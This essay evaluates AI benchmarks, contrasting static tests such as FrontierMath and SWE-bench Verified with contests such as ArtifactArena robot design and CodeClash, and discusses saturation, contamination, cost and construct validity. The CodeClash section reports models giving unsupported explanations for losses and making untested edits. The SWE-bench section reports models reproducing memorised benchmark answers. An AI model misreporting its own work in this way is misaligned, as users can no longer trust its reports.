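A fixed task in a simulator still requires the model to build a machine. Most static benchmarks consist only of questions, so they can test robot design without requiring the model to build anything.

### A design test with nothing to build

*Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboCrafter-QA, a set of 36,000 questions about soft robots, with 3,000 for each of 12 tasks such as walking, climbing and pushing. Each question describes a task and shows two robots as grids of 25 cells, and the model has to pick the one that performs better. To find the right answers, the researchers generated robots by evolutionary search, trained a controller for each one and recorded its score in simulation. Hard questions pair robots with similar scores.

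The researchers tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the better robot on 69 per cent of the easy questions and 62 per cent of the hard ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so many questions, luck should change a model's score on any one task by only a point or two.

Such a test can expose specific mistakes. On the easy questions about jumping, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 9.7 per cent correctly, and all four models scored below 50 per cent. o3-mini evidently distinguished between the robots but ranked them in reverse. The best jumping robot scored 0.04 and the worst −8.44, so the scoring apparently consisted mostly of penalties, perhaps for something the models' answers did not account for.

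RoboCrafter-QA tests whether a model can pick the better of two robots, but not whether it would have thought of either one, chosen workable dimensions or written a controller. ArtifactArena's organisers could test both abilities with little extra work, because they already have the results of tens of thousands of matches. They could show a model two robots from a past match, ask which one won, and compare its accuracy with the rating of the robots it designed.

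Static benchmarks and contests also differ in several other ways.

| | Static benchmark | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores stop at 100% | Ratings have no maximum but can reflect trivial differences |
| Contamination | A memorised answer earns full marks | A memorised robot only draws level with the original |
| Cost | Experts write and check the answers | Models produce many designs, and computers run many matches |
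| Repeatability | Easy to rerun, but noisy if the test is short | Replays agree closely, but new designs may not |
| Clarity | Shows which questions a model failed | Shows who won, often without the reason |
| Comparison over time | Direct, while the test stays the same | Requires old robots as fixed opponents |

### From 5 to 100 per cent in 14 months

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems to its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who condensed weeks of research into a question that a computer could mark. The best model at launch scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. By the end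 of that month, a newer OpenAI model had a perfect score, which LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, attributes to a run by Epoch AI.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |
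| GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 | Corrected | 100% |

Part of the jump from 38 to 88 per cent came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the group corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven more. If no model could score on those 19, the maximum score on the original version was about 62 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved roughly three-fifths of the valid problems. The same adjustment would raise the launch score only from 5 to 8 per cent, so most of the improvement since launch was real.

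GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol now differ by one problem out of 41, which is almost no evidence of which is the better mathematician. Replacing the test with a harder one can also fail to separate models, if most of them solve nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved and allowed each model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four models scored zero, so the test could not separate those four.

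### Can a contest saturate?

Tiwary and colleagues call ArtifactArena "non-saturating" because each strong robot becomes an opponent for later ones. Ratings indeed have no maximum, but they measure how often one robot beats another, not how much better its engineering is. Suppose two robots are identical except that one has a wedge two millimetres lower, and it wins nine matches out of ten by getting underneath the other. Their ratings would differ by 382 points, far more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but the two robots would probably score the same in a test of pushing a heavy block. If models converge on similar robots, the contest could keep ranking them by differences that hardly matter elsewhere.

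A contest can also stop distinguishing between the best models. If they learned to build robots that never fell off or stalled, every match between them would be a five-minute draw and their ratings would bunch together. Draughts likewise always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Ratings would also bunch together if every model found the same best design, since identical robots should each win half their matches. ArtifactArena is far from this, with 316 points between first and third place. How long the gap lasts will depend on how much better robots can get under its rules.

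A more immediate weakness is that ratings don't show progress by the whole field, because their average is fixed. If every model's successor built a much stronger robot and the gaps between the robots stayed the same, the new leaderboard would have the same ratings as the old one. FrontierMath's scores, by contrast, clearly showed that models had improved enormously in a year.

### Faulty tests and memorised answers

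SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault in it, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems. Developers widely used it to compare their models.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

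They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for instance, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. These 82 problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84 per cent. The leading models therefore had little room left to improve honestly.

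OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

Contamination matters more when the tests are faulty. One problem required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. A model that worked out a sound fix on its own would fail, but one that remembered the project's later history could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on this one it recalled when the parameter had appeared.

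Keeping questions private reduces this risk and makes it possible to check for contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what contamination would produce.

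### What contests between programs revealed

In a static benchmark, a programming problem ends when the program passes the hidden tests, whereas real programmers have to decide what to improve next. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) tests how well models make that decision by having them write programs that compete in six games, including poker, a tank battle and Core War. In Core War, programs try to shut each other down inside a simulated computer's memory.

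Two models play a tournament of 15 rounds. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program, and then the two programs compete. The organisers copy the match records into each model's folder before the next round. The model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond these records and any notes it has saved, and it can't see its rival's code. Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

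| Model | Overall rating | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

GPT-5 mini came last at Core War and second at poker. A benchmark with a single game, like ArtifactArena, would have given a very different impression of it depending on which game the organisers picked.

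The match records and edits were more informative than the ratings. The prompt suggested testing each change before submitting it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56 per cent of rounds and GPT-5 in half. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 tested their changes in about one round in five. Every model except the two Claude models made edits unsupported by its analysis or tests in more than 65 per cent of rounds. In 17 per cent of rounds overall, and 46 per cent in the game BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for losing, often after reading only the first lines of a match record. GPT-5 classified the models' work for these counts, and the researchers checked its classifications against their own on 100 examples.

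A conventional coding test would not measure most of this, because it scores only the finished repair. More than 85 per cent of the models' commands ran successfully, so the models could operate the tools, but they often didn't find out whether a change had helped.

A model could win without keeping its files tidy, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created an average of more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. It still finished first, while o3 created fewer than five files and finished third. The ratings did not measure this difference, which would matter to a company that had to maintain the code for years.

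Yang and colleagues also conclude that models recover badly from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of all its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. If a model won 95 per cent of rounds against half its opponents and 45 per cent against the rest, and never changed, it would win 70 per cent overall but only 49 per cent of rounds that followed a loss. The real drop was larger, so a failure to adapt may explain some of it, but the researchers would need to compare rounds against the same opponent to find out how much.

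*LLM Skirmish*, a strategy-game contest with five models and five rounds, shows that a single attempt can be a poor guide to how a model performs over several. Gemini 3 Pro's first programs won 70 per cent of their matches, more than any other model's, so a one-round contest would have ranked it first. Its later programs won only 15 per cent, fewer than any other model's, and the organisers suspect that it had filled its working memory with old match results. Over all five rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 finished first with 85 wins from 100 matches, and Gemini 3 Pro finished last with 26.

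### What happens when the robots are public

Tiwary and colleagues publish every robot in a collection called the Bot Zoo, along with the model's reasoning and the history of the design, which lets outsiders check the results. A contest has no answer key to leak, but the published robots could end up in training data. OpenAI warns that this can happen to public benchmarks and their solutions.

Memorising a robot helps a model less than memorising an answer does on a static benchmark. A model that reproduced GPT-6 Astra's champion exactly would tie with it, and would have to improve the design to take the lead. However, a model that is poor at design could still reach second place from memory, without designing anything. A model could also learn the weaknesses of particular opponents, because the Bot Zoo includes their controllers.

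In an extra experiment on Core War, Yang and colleagues let three models read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. There was no sign that this gave a large advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the program in 99 per cent of rounds, and its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in 13 per cent, and its share rose by 7.8 points. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so some of these changes could be luck.

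Zhang and colleagues improved a small model's best Besiege machines by training it on thousands of a stronger model's designs, and the Bot Zoo could be used the same way. Yang and colleagues recommend their own match records and edits as training material. ArtifactArena's organisers are also releasing the simulator, so a company could train a model on the contest itself by reinforcement learning. That model might become excellent at designing sumo robots without getting better at designing other machines.

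The organisers could check for this with a version of Epoch AI's method. They would split the robots into two halves with similar ratings and kinds of design, then publish one half and keep the other secret. A new model's robot would play against both. If it scored 80 per cent against the public robots and 65 per cent against the secret ones, the model had probably learned something about the public ones in particular. The secret half would also have to stay off the website's match viewer, since a recorded match reveals a robot's body and movements.

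### Cost and repeatability

Human labour is often the largest cost of a good static benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates for SWE-bench Verified, and serious flaws still got through. First Proof (2026) tests systems on new mathematics problems each time. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's attempt at ten problems cost $36, but 30 experts met for two days to grade the solutions from all five systems.

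Running the models can also be expensive. A full attempt at FrontierMath Erdős could cost $20,400, at up to $300 per problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of $19,000 to $26,000 for a run on that benchmark, which places models in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Scores on a static benchmark can therefore depend on the harness at least as much as scores in a robot contest do.

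ArtifactArena needs no experts to write answers or grade robots, and its matches take little computing. A laptop simulates a five-minute match in about five minutes, and Tiwary and colleagues used a server with 446 processor cores. If each core ran one match at laptop speed, the server could finish the 36,000 matches of the Champion Round in about seven hours, even if every match ran to the time limit. Three robots from a new model could play all 59 existing champions in under an hour. Most of the money goes to model calls, and their cost varies widely. In *LLM Skirmish*, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.12 per round, 37 times as much as Grok 4.1 Fast.

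Results on short static tests vary between runs even though the questions are fixed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro took the original version of the test twice and scored 13 per cent both times, but did not solve all the same problems. On the corrected version, the score of a model with a true success rate of 90 per cent would typically vary by about 5 percentage points, or two problems, between runs.

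CodeClash tests repeatability better than ArtifactArena's replay of the same robots, because each of the ten tournaments between two models starts with new programs. When Yang and colleagues resampled their results, more than 98 per cent of pairs of models kept the same order. The ranking is therefore good evidence of how the models would do if they started over, at least in CodeClash's six games.

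### Freezing old robots to compare new models

Static scores are easy to compare over time only if the test stays the same. FrontierMath's 5 per cent and 97.6 per cent come from different versions of the benchmark. First Proof avoids contamination by using new problems in each batch, but this makes its results harder to compare between batches. OpenAI's model solved two more problems in October than in the previous batch, and some of that improvement could have come from easier problems.

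Contests can use fixed opponents. Yang and colleagues built ladders of programs written by people, with 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ranked by their results against each other. A model starts at the bottom. It plays seven rounds against each program it faces and moves up if it wins most of the rounds, including the last.

| Model | Strongest RobotRumble program beaten | Strongest Core War program beaten |
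|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43rd of 58 | 205th of 264 |
| GPT-5 | 51st | 201st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54th | 233rd |
| GPT-5 mini | 57th | 260th |

The table counts places from the strongest human program. Yang and colleagues call GPT-5 mini's 57th and 260th places the best results, which would be true only if places were counted from the bottom. Their description is probably a mistake, because counting from the bottom would put GPT-5 mini almost at the top of both ladders. That would contradict their conclusions that a large gap remained between models and human experts and that the ladder broadly agreed with the main leaderboard. Whichever way places are counted, a new model could climb the same ladder today, and its position would not depend on which other models took part.

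ArtifactArena's organisers could use perhaps ten of their own robots as anchors, with ratings fixed at their October 2026 values. If a robot from 2027 scored 75 per cent against an anchor rated 1310, that would suggest a rating of about 1501 (1310 + 400 log₁₀ 3). The field's average could then rise above 1000, which would show readers that models had improved.

The organisers would have to keep using the same version of MuJoCo, since a change in how it computes contacts could make an old wedge robot stronger or weaker. They should also keep some of the ten anchor robots secret, or developers could tune their models to beat those ten.

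A set of anchors is a kind of static benchmark, and it can saturate. Once new robots win every match against all ten anchors, the results can't measure how much stronger the new robots are. The organisers would need to add a stronger anchor before this happens, while some robots can still lose to the old ones. If the second generation of anchors scored 90 per cent against the first, and the third scored 90 per cent against the second, the formula would predict a score of about 99 per cent for the third against the first.

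The old robots would still be available, so the organisers could play the third generation against the first. A score near 99 per cent would support using one scale for all three generations. If the third generation scored only 70 per cent, its designers would have improved more at beating recent robots than at beating robots in general.

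## Whether a high rank shows engineering ability

Fixed opponents would make ratings comparable from one year to the next, but the ratings could still measure an ability other than engineering, even if the benchmark is also cheap to run, repeatable and hard to saturate.

### The evidence a claim of ability needs

Engineering ability is what social scientists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer it from test scores, so they need evidence that the scores depend on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies several kinds of evidence from psychological testing to language-model benchmarks. ArtifactArena has some of this evidence but lacks most of it.

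| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence for ArtifactArena |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like the ability? | Strong: models design machines that have to work |
| Content | Do the tasks cover the ability's important aspects? | Weak: one game on one flat platform |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with tests of similar abilities? | No published study |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other abilities? | No published study |
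| Criterion | Do scores predict results that matter outside the test? | No published study |

Whether a high rank shows engineering ability depends on how one defines that ability. Tiwary and colleagues claim only that their ratings measure "competitive physical design and control" in simulation. The match results are almost direct evidence for this, since a model whose robots keep winning is good at designing robots that win. Many readers will want to conclude more broadly that a higher-ranked model is better at choosing shapes, materials, motors and programs so that a new machine does its job within given limits. One game tests only a small part of that ability, since no robot in it has to position a part to within a millimetre, survive a year of wear or stay within a budget.

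### The case for judging models by what they build

Tiwary and colleagues want to judge language models by what they build. Their paper opens with the example of Betty, a New Caledonian crow. In 2002 researchers showed her a straight piece of wire and a bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. She bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. She could not explain her solution, but the hook was enough evidence of her intelligence.

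Much of engineering consists of making parts work together, which a contest tests and a set of separate tests would miss. A model might answer questions about torque, friction and Python correctly and still design a robot whose motors are too weak for its weight. A robot with an excellent wedge still loses if its program drives it out of the ring. The model also has to design for opponents it has never seen, which is closer to engineering for an uncertain world than solving a problem with a known answer is.

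The open-ended task also lets a model succeed in ways the organisers did not foresee. GPT-5.4 designed a robot called Shiftplow that moves its ballast forward when it pushes, and back when it turns or escapes from the edge. A test with a fixed list of correct designs would not have credited it. Anyone can also open the robot's files and check how the mechanism works, which is impossible with an exam score alone.

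Tiwary and colleagues found that the most successful models differ from the others by turning the vague goal of building the best robot into smaller problems that they can test, and then finding a physical solution to each. When Claude Fable 5.1 designed Groundhog Tungsten, a robot with a blade and a lifting arm, it treated lifting, pushing and dropping the opponent as separate problems, and wrote a controller that adjusts the lifting angle to the opponent's mass. Engineers work in much the same way, and a multiple-choice test would show little of this ability.

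A robot that beats many different rivals probably required real engineering, but there is less reason to think that the difference between second place and sixth reflects a difference in engineering. If all the leading models have the basic skills, their order may depend on whichever skill varies most between them, which could be as narrow as familiarity with a file format.

### Five skills in one rating

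To do well, a model needs at least physical reasoning, fluency in MuJoCo's file format, skill in programming controllers, a sense of strategy, and knowledge of existing combat robots. The published data give some evidence about each, but only an experiment that changes one while holding the others constant could show how much it contributes to the ranking.

#### Physical reasoning

Some controllers suggest careful reasoning about mechanics. Grok 4.6, for instance, calculated the distance to the edge from its robot's rectangular outline, because a corner can stick out over the drop while the centre is still safe. But a model can copy a sensible rule from its training data, or write a convincing explanation for a design it reached in some other way.

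The organisers could use robots they already have to check how well each model's stated reasoning matches its design. Every reply includes the model's own calculation of the robot's total mass, which they could compare with the true figure computed by the simulator for the 4,384 robots it could build in the large sampling run. Adding up masses is an easy part of mechanics, so a poor match would reveal much more than a good one.

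A harder test would change the physics and describe the change in the prompt. On Earth, a robot moving at 10 metres per second on rubber wheels needs at least 3.2 metres to stop. Under the Moon's gravity it would need about 19 metres, more than the width of the platform. A model that reasons from the stated gravity would design a slower robot or make it brake much earlier. If the model designed the robot as it would for Earth, the robot would drive off the edge.

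Swapping the friction coefficients of two materials would be even simpler. Suppose the prompt listed 0.25 for rubber and 1.6 for plastic, the reverse of their original values. An 800-kilogram robot could then push with about 12,560 newtons on plastic tyres but only 1,960 on rubber ones. The share of a model's robots that still had rubber tyres would show how often it designs from memory instead of from the numbers in the prompt.

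#### Fluency in the file format

The experiments with GPT-5 and with a simplified robot language showed that notation can determine whether a design works at all. To measure the effect of notation on the ranking, the organisers could rename every element and attribute in MJCF, so that `geom` became `solid` and `joint` became `pivot`, and have a short program translate the finished file back. The long guide to the format already in the prompt would use the new names.

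The robots, rules and physics would stay the same, but a model would benefit much less from having trained on thousands of MuJoCo files. If every model's share of qualifying robots fell by about the same amount, familiarity with the format would explain little of the ranking. If the share fell much further for one company's models than for the rest, part of their rating would come from having seen more MuJoCo files.

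#### Controller programming

To separate the effect of a robot's body from that of its controller, each model could write a new controller for every other model's body. Directly swapping the existing controllers would mostly produce errors, because a controller refers to each motor by name and usually depends on the robot's exact dimensions.

| | Controller by A | Controller by B |
|---|---|---|
| Body by A | 1500 | 1350 |
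| Body by B | 1250 | 1300 |

Model A's own robot leads model B's by 200 points. Robots with A's body average 1425 and those with B's average 1275, so the bodies account for 150 points of the lead. Robots with A's controller average 1375 and those with B's average 1325, so the controllers account for the other 50. The two robots whose body and controller come from the same model average 1400, and the two mixed ones average 1300, because each body does better with its own designer's controller. This 100-point difference would support the argument that fitting the parts together is a separate skill.

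For the five leading models, ten attempts at each of the 25 combinations would take 250 calls. The result would be much more useful to someone who wants a model to design machine parts and doesn't need it to program.

#### Strategy

In the runs with revision, 63 per cent of the controllers had distinct modes of behaviour and conditions for switching between them. In one of the subtler tactics, Kimi K3's controller brakes sharply near the edge so that the opponent's momentum carries it off the platform.

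A model with good tactics could still lose because its robot steers badly. The organisers could test strategy alone by giving every model the same robot and a set of ready-made commands for driving, turning and lifting. The model would write only the code that decides when to use them. They could also have a person write one battle plan and every model build a robot to carry it out, which would test engineering with the strategy held fixed.

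#### Recall of known designs

Wedges have a long history in robot combat, so the many wedges among the entries can't show whether a model reasoned its way to the idea. Unusual designs are better evidence. In the sample that Tiwary and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra had designed 16 lifting robots that roll on spheres, which is rare among combat robots. GPT-6 Astra can evidently depart from familiar designs, but nine of the 16 failed to qualify, mostly because they exceeded the size limit or barely moved.

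To make recall less useful, the organisers would need a contest with no history of human designs. For example, two robots could stand on a large seesaw, each trying to keep its own end down. If the models finished in roughly the same order on the seesaw as on the platform, knowledge of combat robots could not explain much of the ranking.

### Control skill when the body is fixed

Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well models control robots they did not design. The study tested models from five providers on simple balancing tasks, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm, and compared four ways of connecting a model to a robot. Much of the work used the MuJoCo simulator.

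| Connection | What the model does | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each movement or force as the robot moves | Success in kitchen tasks with the arm ranged from 0 to 5.5% |
| Programmatic control | Writes a Python controller beforehand | The best controllers balanced the four-legged robot for almost two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Sets up the training of a controller | Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller for a new pinball-like task |
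| Policy control | Gives instructions to a ready-trained controller | Claude Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 on navigation |

Combined scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Most combinations of model and task had 35 trials, and all the models received the same fixed prompt for each kind of connection.

Programmatic control is the closest to what models do in ArtifactArena. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote controllers for the four-legged robot that were about as good as those of the best Claude models, but they did far worse than the Claude models when they had to control the motors directly. A model's rank can therefore depend on how it controls the robot, even when the robot and the task stay the same, and ArtifactArena tests only one of these methods.

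The choice of body matters just as much. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. In ArtifactArena, a designer can avoid this difficulty by putting the robot on wheels. That is sound engineering, but it makes a high rank poor evidence that a model could control a robot with legs.

ArtifactArena does not test whether a model can locate objects, because its controllers receive every position exactly. Locating objects was evidently a large part of the models' difficulty with the robot arm. When Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to identify an object and measure its distance, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

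Berman and colleagues also worried that models might be recalling solutions, because balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop are standard exercises that appear often in training data. They therefore invented TwinFlipper, in which the model uses pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air. Bouncing the ball gently works better than slamming it upwards. All the models did badly when they controlled the flippers directly.

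On the tasks with a natural end point, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts. The newer models did better mainly on later attempts, after receiving feedback on what had gone wrong. ArtifactArena's separate attempts and revision runs may therefore measure different abilities, which would help explain why the choice of harness changes the ranking.

Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both Anthropic's tests and ArtifactArena, so the two rankings can't be compared. The newest test of control with a fixed body, by Artificial Analysis, covers later models. On its humanoid tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 points out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43. Their predecessors finished in the same order in ArtifactArena, so GPT-6 Astra's lead there may reflect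 better controllers as well as better bodies. Skill in the Artificial Analysis test varied greatly between tasks. All the models could make the humanoid walk to a goal, but in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in a dishwasher rack.

### Comparing the ranking with a general index

If ArtifactArena ranked models in the same order as an average of many ordinary benchmarks, there would be little reason to test them on robot design. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At the time of Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

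ArtifactArena ranks these three models in the same order, since GPT-5.6 Sol is outside its top three. The rank correlation is therefore 1, but three models would be in the same order by chance one time in six. Adding Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came third in ArtifactArena, lowers the correlation to 0.8 if it ranks below GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, as Lee's list suggests. With four models, a correlation at least that high would also occur by chance one time in six. Tiwary and colleagues give exact ratings for only three models in their text and show the others in a chart. A proper comparison would need all 21 ratings and an index score for each model.

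On the separate parts of the index, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If ArtifactArena mainly tested software engineering, one might expect Claude Fable 5.1 to win it. Claude Fable 5.1 did beat GPT-6 Astra in the open-ended workshop, where models write tests and work with files as software engineers do. This fits with the workshop relying more on software skills, though two models are far too few to establish that.

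#### Why a low correlation is hard to interpret

The simplest mathematical account of test scores treats each one as a mixture of a shared ability, something peculiar to that test, and error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses this account to explain why several tests of one ability should agree with each other. It also explains why noise makes them agree less:

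observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability. Suppose a robot contest has a true correlation of 0.9 with a perfectly reliable index, but the contest's own reliability is only 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.64, the same as for a perfectly reliable contest with a true correlation of 0.64. The first contest measures nearly the same thing as the index but with a lot of noise, while part of what the second measures is not captured by the index.

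To tell them apart, the organisers need to know how much a model's rating changes when it designs new robots. They can't learn this by replaying the old ones.

In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with Artificial Analysis's general index. McPheeters suggests that companies tune their models for the most popular benchmarks, so a less familiar test produces a different ranking.

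With only nine models, an observed correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Three of the models scored between 37 and 39, while the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five runs were 18 points apart, so repeating the test could easily change the order of those three.

The scores still agree with the results of two other unusual coding tests, which is one good sign that they are more than noise. This would be stronger evidence if McPheeters had chosen those two tests before seeing the correlations. The benchmark's agreement with other tests also depends on its version. Scores from an earlier version correlated closely with those from Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work at a computer's command line, but scores from the new version do not. Both the models and the harness changed between the versions.

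#### What pattern to look for

A single correlation with a general index can't show whether a high rank reflects engineering ability. A good test of engineering should correlate strongly with other engineering tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of anything else (discriminant validity).

| Agreement with other design tests | Agreement with a general index | Likely explanation |
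|---|---|---|
| High | High | The contest mostly measures general capability |
| High | Lower | The contest measures a distinct design skill |
| Low | High | General ability matters more than design skill |
| Low | Low | The ratings are noisy, or the skill is peculiar to this game |

One suitable design test is BuildArena, by Xia and colleagues, whose conference version covers twelve models. A newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks across eleven fields, including related ones such as hardware design and unrelated ones such as law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). If ArtifactArena's ratings followed the hardware design scores much more closely than the law scores, that would be good evidence of a distinct engineering skill.

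The only comparison available so far is weak evidence. On the two mechanical design tasks in RLE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra averaged a few points more than Claude Fable 5.1, the same order as in ArtifactArena. Even a study of all 21 models would leave some doubt, because an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.55 to 0.92.

### From test scores to work

Epoch AI tested how well models do its own work by giving them tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent each. The same two models are 229 points apart in ArtifactArena.

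In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the staff standard.

These results show that a model can lead an index built from many benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. Without direct evidence, there is even less reason to expect a contest based on one game to predict job performance. The results are not evidence against ArtifactArena as a test of mechanical design, because Epoch AI's staff don't design machines.

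Engineers could supply that evidence by doing in their own field what Epoch AI did. They could give the 21 models real design jobs, such as a bracket for a heavy pump or a gripper for soft fruit, and grade the designs without knowing which model produced them. If the models that design the best fighting robots received the best grades, the contest would have criterion validity for design work. Someone choosing a model could then use the robot matches instead of expert grading, because the matches are cheaper.

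### What human designers would add

ArtifactArena is open to robots designed by people, but Tiwary and colleagues report no such entry, so the ratings in their paper only compare models with each other. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1539 doesn't show whether an experienced builder would admire its robot or a student could beat it after a weekend's work.

Other contests show that it is hard to guess where people would rank. In the StarCraft benchmark, GPT-6 Astra beat all the other models but won only 7 per cent of its games against the three best programs written by people. That is a gap of about 450 Elo points, roughly twice GPT-6 Astra's lead in ArtifactArena. An earlier version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), used a scale on which the best human-written program scored 100 and a simple demonstration program scored 0.

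The result was different in graphic design. In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), people vote between designs for real clients without knowing who made them. The human designs rank second with a rating of 1739, behind an unreleased system called Gestalt at 1931. Claude Fable 5.2 is just behind the human designs at 1713, so people would choose the human work over Claude's only about 54 per cent of the time.

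A person designing a robot for a human baseline might spend days on it and test it in hundreds of simulated matches, while the models had ten calls. To make the comparison fair, the organisers should report each person's hours and matches along with the rating. They should also recruit people with different levels of experience, because one excellent builder would show only what is possible.

Human entrants could also help show what the contest measures. Suppose ten experienced robot builders and ten programmers with no mechanical training each designed a robot, and the same language model helped all of them with MuJoCo's file format. If the builders' robots won most of the matches between the two groups, that would be good evidence that the contest rewards mechanical engineering. If the programmers' robots won, a high rating would probably depend more on skill at writing controllers, and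 GPT-6 Astra's first place would be weaker evidence that it can design a good machine.
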